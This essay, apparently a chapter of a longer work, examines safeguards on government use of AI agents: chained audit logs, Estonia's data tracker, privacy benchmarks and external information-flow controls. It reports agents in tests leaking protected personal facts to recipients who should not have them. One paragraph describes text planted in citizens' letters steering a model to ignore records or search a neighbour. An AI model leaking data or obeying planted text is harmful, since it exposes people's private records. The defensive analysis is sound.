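An audit log is of little use if the person who misused the system can edit the log unnoticed. Engineers make such edits detectable by chaining the entries. Each entry records the official, the case, the stated reason, the query and the time, plus a fingerprint of the previous entry. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes the code. If somebody deletes entry 40, the fingerprint in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the agency needs to regularly send the latest one to an outside body for safekeeping.

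The chain makes it possible to detect changes to the entries, but not entries that were false when they were made. An official could look up a former girlfriend and type "tenancy check" as the reason, and the chain would still be intact.

Borking and colleagues pointed out that protections wrapped around an agent can log only its external activities. Software outside a language model can likewise record every query and result, but not why the model chose each query. The model can write down a reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not match what led to the choice. The agency could instead save everything the model had read at each step, so that an auditor could run the step again, but the log would then contain the whole dossier and need as much protection as the original records.

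Automatic deletion requires the agency to know where every copy is. A tracking system gives each file a number and records every copy or summary made from it, with its location and expiry date. When one expires, the system sends a deletion order to its location. The agency can also encrypt all copies and later destroy the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable.

Both methods fail once the data leave the system as a photograph, a retyped sentence or an ordinary spreadsheet. Staff shared ICE's Medicaid file in a chat, for example. A dossier made of links, which fetches each fact from the original database when someone opens it, would leave fewer copies and pick up corrections. But if the facts change after an official has acted on them, a court may need to know what the official saw at the time, so the agency has to keep some record of it.

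### Estonia shows people who looked

Estonia has gone further than most countries in building such controls into everyday government. Its agencies keep their own databases and exchange records over a network called X-Road. A joint Estonian and Finnish institute has developed the network's core software since 2018, according to Nortal, an IT company. The Estonian official Raul Rikk told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony posted on openparliament.ca, that organisations must apply to join and meet security rules. The network encrypts, logs and time-stamps each exchange. Users receive predefined data through a particular service rather than direct access to a database. Nortal counted 1,083 member organisations in the network's logs between December 2025 and May 2026. Most were companies, but government bodies accounted for 75% of the traffic.

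Predefined services restrict an agent to the queries they offer, though it could still choose which services to call and in what order. However, X-Road doesn't check whether a particular official had a good reason to make a query.

The data tracker leaves part of that question to citizens. Since 2017, people have been able to log in to the state portal and see who looked at their records, when and why. According to e-Estonia, a site that promotes the country's digital services, the aim is to let people connect log entries with events in their lives. For example, someone who saw a doctor on Tuesday would expect an entry from that day but might question one from Thursday.

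The tracker's main gap has been its coverage. Joining was voluntary, and *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that only 22 of more than 300 state databases had joined. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill to make joining compulsory by the end of 2030 at the latest, but parliament still has to pass the bill. People would be able to see entries for three years, though entries from criminal investigations would appear only after the restriction on them ended.

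*Data tracker*, from the state's Information System Authority (RIA), explains that the owner of each database has had to build its own connection. Under the bill, the agency that asked for the data would have to report the query, because it knows best why it asked. That is sensible, but it means the agency describes its own purpose.

Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the data tracker had helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). It is hard to tell how much misuse people miss without a count of how many check their entries or complain.

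Estonia has also shown that it will cut off an agency that doesn't comply. Investigators got automated access to bank data through the enforcement register on condition that, from 1 October 2026, people could see the queries. The tax board and the bailiffs connected to the tracker in time, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not. Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the justice ministry ordered their access closed that month. Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the head of the security service soon asked for access back, arguing that the law doesn't require the tracker for security duties and vetting. His agency wants to see balances and transactions as well as whether an account exists.

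An agent would make the tracker harder to read but more revealing. One question about Ann Marsh could put a dozen entries on her page. If the agent had also looked up her former partner and her son in other databases, entries would appear on their pages too, and the family could see how far the search had spread. But the tracker would list each record separately and would not show that the agent had combined them.

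### Do language models respect the setting?

Another approach relies on the model's own judgement. Researchers have tested this using contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated email, document, calendar and other programs. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a background check among the files and passes details of it to the hiring manager, who does not need them. The agents could complete every task without revealing protected facts, but they did not see the list of those facts. A separate language model judged whether any protected facts had reached the wrong person.

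The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around the model also made a difference: Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in another program, OpenClaw. Giving an agent the same task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Of the privacy laws in the test, they most often broke the American law on school records.

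These rates are much higher than an ordinary office would see, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions designed to elicit oversharing and kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked, so the comparisons between agents are more reliable than the percentages.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested longer stretches of work, using 986 sequences of four to eight tasks with new emails and notes arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it. Six models without special protection avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences without a leak. Small risks add up across tasks, so an agent that avoids leaks in 89.5% of single tasks would get through six without one about 51% of the time if the tasks were independent.

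Telling three of the models to protect privacy changed the failure rate on single tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and made one model worse. PrivacyFlow, which makes the agent plan first, worked far better. The agent notes where each fact came from and why someone shared it, works out what the recipient could infer, and removes what the task doesn't need. This cut failures on single tasks by 53% to 80%, although nothing forces the agent to follow its plan. DeepSeek V3.2 also became less useful, with its score for completing the work falling from 0.902 to 0.716, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost very little usefulness.

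An agency that trains a model further on its own files could undo some of this care. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that even harmless extra training can break a model's ability to judge what to share with whom. The tests also provide little evidence of how models would behave in benefits offices. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all its criteria for government use, such as realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

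More fundamentally, these benchmarks only count leaks to people who shouldn't have a fact. An official investigating Ann Marsh may be entitled to see every record in her file, so an agent with a perfect score could still write the dossier for that official.

### Checks outside the model

A more dependable design uses software separate from the model to control what the agent shares. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, FlowSeal, which labels each sensitive record by its source. Whenever the agent tries to write to or share something through a tool, the software checks whether labelled information would reach someone who may not have it. The agent can't skip this check, whatever anyone has persuaded it to do. In tests against people trying to extract secrets, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The agent still completed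 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

Staab and colleagues describe two other systems that take related approaches. CaMeL restricts where an agent may send data, and FIDES labels data by how confidential and trustworthy they are.

Labels could stop Schermer's agent from combining two databases that it may only search separately. If the school's copy of Ann Marsh's address were labelled "for contacting parents", the software could keep it out of a housing report, even if the agent was allowed to read both files. But a model might use anything it has read in anything it writes afterwards. A strict system must therefore treat everything the model writes after reading the school's file as school data, which soon makes the agent useless. A looser system must check whether the address appears in different words. For this check, FlowSeal uses a language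 model that never sees the conversation. A ministry that wants to use the school's addresses for housing checks can also change the label.

Outside checks also help when somebody has planted text in a record. Government files are full of letters, forms and anonymous tips from the public. A language model receives this text in the same stream as its instructions, so it may treat a sentence in a letter as an order, perhaps to ignore another record or look up a neighbour. Newer models make this mistake less often, but no agency should assume that they never will. A misled agent still can't open a database its credential doesn't cover, but it can write a false summary of the records it was allowed to read. Someone should therefore compare important statements with the originals.

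### One request through a protected design

Suppose a council has installed all these safeguards, and Ann Marsh and 39 other tenants have signed a petition about damp. A housing manager wants to get rid of the petitioners. The council may lawfully check whether tenants still live in their flats, so he opens a tenancy check on Marsh.

The gatekeeper confirms that the case is real and assigned to the right official, then issues a credential for one query to the population register. The agent checks whether Ann Marsh's main address is now somewhere else, and the register returns "yes". The manager doesn't learn the new address, and the agent can't reach the hospital record or the school's note about who may collect her son. The log stores the query and sends its fingerprint to an outside body, and the credential expires. Ann can later see on a tracker that the housing office checked her tenancy.

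The design has kept the manager from seeing her new address and much of the information that could put her in danger, but she may still lose her flat. If she is staying elsewhere only until her former partner stops coming round, the answer is true but misleading. The rule that hid her other records has also hidden her reason for being away, so the council would have to ask her for it.

The software also doesn't test why the manager chose her. Suppose the council has 2,000 tenants and ran 50 tenancy checks this year, 30 of them on people who signed the petition. A random selection of 50 tenants would have included about one signatory. Each of the 30 log entries gives a genuine case, a lawful purpose and a permitted question. An auditor would notice the pattern only by comparing the names with the petition, which isn't in the log.

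## Who checks the officials, and do the checks work?

An auditor with both the council's log and the tenants' petition would probably have caught the housing manager. But somebody has to employ that auditor, let them ask for papers outside the log, and stop the manager from having them transferred. A check on officials needs power, information and independence, and most of the checks governments rely on lack at least one.

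### Assessments and registers

An impact assessment can prevent harm only if officials write it before the system starts and somebody who reads it can refuse to go ahead. A public register mainly helps outsiders, because journalists, lawyers and the people affected can use it to work out what to ask about.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that since 2002, American agencies have had to assess the effects on privacy before they develop or buy technology that collects information on identifiable people. ICE published such an assessment for RAVEn, but Loftus reports that it has published none for ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told him that the app had skipped the usual process for preventing abuse.

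ELITE does appear in DHS's yearly AI inventory. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for these inventories. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) calls a use of AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the tool, write an impact assessment, have a colleague from outside the project review it, monitor the results, train users and, where appropriate, offer appeals. Agencies must presume that some uses, such as identifying criminal suspects, are high-impact, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing.

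DHS did this for ELITE, arguing that the addresses the AI extracts are not a principal basis for any enforcement decision and that officers "review and validate" its output before they act.

Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an officer's involvement does not by itself exempt it from the safeguards. If it did, any agency could avoid them by adding a human reviewer at the end of the process, and reviewers often miss errors.

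OMB's AI rules exclude software that follows only human-written rules. That may describe ELITE's map and confidence score, so DHS may have to defend only the program that reads addresses. This is a serious gap, because the rules would also have excluded the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Even so, an address could easily be a principal basis for deciding which home to visit. DHS could test this by counting the visits that would not have happened without an AI-read address and checking how often the AI misread addresses. Suppose the AI reads 10,000 addresses and gets 2% wrong, and officers catch four in five of the mistakes. They would still go to 40 wrong homes. DHS publishes no error rate, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the classification.

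ELITE is one of many exemptions. In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but exempt, according to FedScoop. OMB also lets agencies waive particular safeguards, but few do, perhaps partly because waivers involve more paperwork. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. An official who exempts a tool by reclassifying it has to notify the agency's chief AI officer, and OMB sees the document only if it asks.

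A high-impact label doesn't guarantee the safeguards either. ICE labelled Mobile Fortify, the facial recognition app from the Oregon raid, as high-impact, but officers were using it before ICE had finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact tool that lacked the safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS published nothing until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had by then filled in most of the missing sections. But it had also reclassified a border agency's identity app without giving a reason, and deleted the description of the app's safeguards.

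The deadline had some effect elsewhere. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 tools and withdrew or retired four others, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped any use that did not meet the requirements.

### GAO's review of the guidance

OMB gives limited help to agencies that want to assess a software agent properly. For its March 2026 report, GAO asked 12 experts which privacy risks AI creates, then checked whether OMB's guidance addressed the ten they named. Two of those risks, combining pieces of data about a person and reusing data for a new purpose, describe much of what a data-integration agent does.

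OMB's guidance does not specify which privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO also checked it against ten practical challenges and found that it fully addressed two (training staff, and expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place) and partly addressed the other eight. The guidance does not explain how to store sensitive data so that staff can separate it from other data, or how a privacy impact assessment should deal with AI.

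GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on the eight challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft, and GAO can't force it to act. GAO assessed written guidance, so an agency's actual practice might be much better or worse.

### Approval before a search

Judges, prosecutors, boards or committees approve searches or systems, depending on the jurisdiction. In 2021, in a case about Estonian police who wanted phone records, the EU's Court of Justice held that the public prosecutor was not independent enough to approve the request, because a prosecutor directs the investigation and may later argue the case in court.

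Even an independent judge depends on what the agency discloses. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had been unlawfully keeping surveillance data for years. The people who approved warrants kept doing so because MI5 had not told them about the problem.

In the United States, the 1988 matching law requires every agency that takes part in record-matching programs to have a data integrity board. The board is made up of the agency's own senior officials, including its inspector general if it has one. Each matching agreement needs the board's approval, and the board must consider whether the match is worth its cost.

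GAO examined these boards in 1993 and found no case in which one had refused a new match or permanently cancelled an existing one. Many of the cost estimates were too poor to support a decision. When GAO looked again in 2014, agencies still disagreed about which comparisons the law covered, and some officials complained that the process was so slow that it discouraged useful matches. Staff may drop bad proposals before a board sees them. But on this record the boards have been a burden and have provided little protection, probably because their members work for the agency that wants the match.

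A board also has nothing to approve if the agency decides the law doesn't apply. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public matching agreement for the health department addresses in ELITE, and couldn't determine whether ELITE legally counts as a matching program.

A committee with no legal power has done better at least once. In 2020 the developers of a British system for predicting gun and knife crime found a coding error. They had put the system's accuracy as high as 75%, but it was actually below 20%. The ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police unanimously refused to support further work, and the police never used the system. The committee had outside members and published its papers, so the force could not have quietly ignored its advice.

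### Supervision during use

Supervision covers what officials actually do, rather than the plans they get approved, and much of it happens inside the agency. According to Loftus, ICE gave new deportation officers access to ELITE before they had passed full background checks. Five ICE officials in different regions told him that officers without completed checks were still working at the agency, some almost a year after ICE hired them.

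An outside supervisor can do much more, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) showed with Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol analyses data that national police forces send it. Its rules let it hold data on certain groups of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. But police had been sending it huge unsorted files, including the entire contents of phones, so Europol was also holding data on people with no known link to crime.

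The EDPS could inspect Europol's systems and give it binding orders. It reprimanded Europol in 2020, and in January 2022 it ordered the agency to sort any new file within six months and delete data on people it could not link to crime. The EDPS gave Europol a year to do the same for files it already held.

Before the year ran out, a new EU law took effect in June 2022 that gives Europol 18 months to sort a file, and up to three years in some cases. It also let Europol keep using old files, including those covered by the deletion order, for investigations that national police asked it to support. The EDPS argued that this undermined its independence and sued, but in 2023 the EU's General Court ruled the case inadmissible without deciding whether the new provisions were lawful.

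Europol's supporters reasonably argued that analysts often can't tell which people in a seized phone's data matter until they have studied it, and that six months may be too short for a large case. Parliament and the member states also changed the law openly, which is how a democracy should extend police powers. The provisions on old files are much harder to defend, because they legalised a practice that the supervisor had just found unlawful. An agency that expects lawmakers to legalise its violations has less reason to obey the supervisor's next order.

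The United States has no equivalent of the EDPS. Inspectors general investigate their own departments, but they can't order a department to delete data, and they are easier to remove than the EDPS. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

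### Reading the logs

A log is useful only if it records what an auditor needs. In a Finnish hospital in the early 1990s, a nurse with HIV suspected that her colleagues had read her patient file. She could not prove it because the hospital's system showed only the last five consultations and identified the department, not the person. In *I v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated her right to private life by failing to protect the file, and it did not require her to prove who had read it.

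Somebody also has to read the log. Suppose an officer looks up his former girlfriend 30 times in a year, and an auditor checks a random 1% of all searches. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 30 is about 26%. If the auditor recognises a bad search only half the time, the chance of catching the officer falls to about 14%. Looking for patterns would be better, such as an officer repeatedly searching for the same name without a case.

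Outsiders sometimes check the officials. In 2025 reporters at 404 Media obtained logs of licence-plate searches and found that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman. The officer had typed, as the reason, that she "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that emerged later described a death investigation. The public learned of the search because the officer had entered a candid reason and public records laws let reporters read the log. The search would have attracted little attention if the officer had typed only "investigation".

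The Office of Congresswoman Trahan proposes giving an investigative body live data on how agencies' systems are being used, so that it could investigate without waiting for a complaint or a leak.

### Telling the person

People can often spot mistakes in their own records that no auditor would notice, but only if they know the records exist. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, which put her on the no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January.

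The government refused for years to tell her whether she was on a list or why, arguing that an answer would harm national security. She learned about the form only when her lawsuit went to trial, and in 2014 the judge ordered the government to trace the mistake through its databases and remove it. She was able to get the record corrected, but it took nine years and millions of dollars in legal fees.

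People have even less chance to correct errors in ELITE. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no sign that anyone had been notified of a match or given a chance to check it. If ELITE is a matching program, the 1988 law requires both before the government acts against someone. Without notice, an immigrant may not learn which address ICE has on file until officers come to the door, when it is too late to correct it.

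OMB requires appeals for high-impact tools only "when appropriate", and agencies interpret that loosely. In its July update, DHS reclassified Answer Engine, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, as high-impact. FedScoop reports that the tool's entry lists an appeal process as not applicable, although Tom Bowman of CDT warned that the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from flying.

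Notice also has to reach the person, and Centrelink's letters to Deanna Amato never reached her. An agency that has joined five databases to find someone has little excuse for not using that information to deliver the letter.

### Courts and compensation

The Oregon case shows that a lawsuit can reveal how officers use software, but that a judge may be able to do little about the software itself. The public knew almost nothing about how officers used ELITE until they testified under oath. According to Fox News, Judge Kasubhai stopped warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless officers first assess whether the person is likely to escape, and ordered the government to document and regularly report any it makes.

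The government replied that ICE's acting director had already told officers in a January memo to record such assessments. The judge doubted that officers were following the memo, Biometric Update reports. But the plaintiffs had challenged the arrests, not the ELITE app, so officers can still use it to choose where to go.

When several agencies share data, a victim seeking compensation may also not know which of them caused the harm. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in 2024 in the case of Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman under investigation for the murder of a journalist. The Slovak police had Europol examine phones containing his intimate messages, and the messages reached the press. The court held Europol and Slovakia jointly liable, so Kočner didn't have to show which of them had leaked the material.

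Joint liability is a sensible rule whenever agencies combine records, since an agency can't avoid liability by blaming its partner. But the court awarded Kočner only €2,000, which is unlikely to change how a police agency behaves. In the United States he might have got nothing under the Privacy Act, which compensates only financial loss.

### Can a supplier set limits?

A company that supplies the language model can also restrict how officials use it. According to Just Security, Anthropic's contract for a pilot programme on the US military's classified systems prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued.

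The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the contract needed no such limits because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Democratic accountability is another argument against them, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. A military that relies on a supplier's software also needs to know that it will work for every lawful task.

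Anthropic's chief executive answered that the law permits too much, because AI can turn records that agencies buy without a warrant into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". If he is right about the law, as the legal position on purchased data suggests, "any lawful use" includes much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a security risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October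 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases concern how the government treated the company, so neither settles what counts as mass surveillance.

A supplier's limits are a fragile check on officials. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use". OpenAI, one of the eight, says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance. But the Pentagon doesn't count buying commercial data as surveillance, so such a ban may prevent very little. A supplier may also be unable to see what officials do on a classified network. Anthropic's disputed term protected Americans, so it wouldn't help most of the people ICE looks up.

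### How much has to stay secret?

Officials have good reasons to hide a live investigation. If Ann Marsh really were subletting her flat, a warning letter would give her time to move the subtenant out. Telling a suspected trafficker about a search could put a witness in danger. But these reasons apply to particular people for a limited time. German law, for instance, generally requires police to tell people that they were under covert surveillance once doing so no longer endangers the investigation.

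Secrecy about the system as a whole is harder to justify. Suspects learn nothing useful from the number of searches, the share of leads that were wrong or the list of databases an agency may lawfully open. The Dutch government's argument for hiding SyRI's warning signs is stronger, but how strong depends on the sign. People who want to avoid being flagged for undeclared income in the tax records have to declare it. A cheat can easily avoid a sign such as a recent change of address, but that sign is weak evidence and innocent people will often trigger it.

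Outside bodies can also examine secret information without making it public. The EDPS could examine Europol's files, and a court can read a risk model behind closed doors. Ibrahim's case shows why somebody outside the agency should do this. The government told the court that it was protecting national security, but part of what it was keeping secret was a form that had been filled in incorrectly.

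Legislators also have trouble checking officials. In February 2026, senators asked ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, whether DHS kept a database of any kind that could include faces, licence plates or addresses. "We don't have a database," he replied, according to a letter from the Office of Congressman Goldman (2026). By then, ICE officers were using an app that shows people's addresses on a map. Lyons may have thought the question was about protesters, since he had told a House committee two days earlier that no database was tracking American citizens. If the senators had been able to inspect the systems, they would not have had to guess what he meant.

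### What each check needs

| Check | Power | Information | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment and register | To delay or stop a system before use | Every data source, the tool's full functions and its tested error rates | A reviewer who doesn't answer to the project's managers |
| Prior approval | To refuse a search or narrow it | The evidence for the search, and the agency's past breaches | A judge or body with no part in the investigation |
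| Supervision during use | To enter, inspect, suspend and order deletion | Direct access to the systems and the data | Secure tenure and budget, and orders that lawmakers don't cancel afterwards |
| Audit of logs | To question officers and refer cases for discipline | Complete logs, plus case files and other facts to compare them with | Auditors from outside the unit that searches |
| Notice and correction | To have an error corrected in every copy | What the record contains, where it came from and who has used it | An appeal to someone other than the official who made the decision |
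| Courts and compensation | To stop a practice and award enough money to matter | Testimony and documents from every agency involved | Judges whom the government can't remove, and lawyers whom ordinary people can afford |
| Supplier limits | To withdraw the software | A view of how officials are using it | Enough other income to risk losing the contract |
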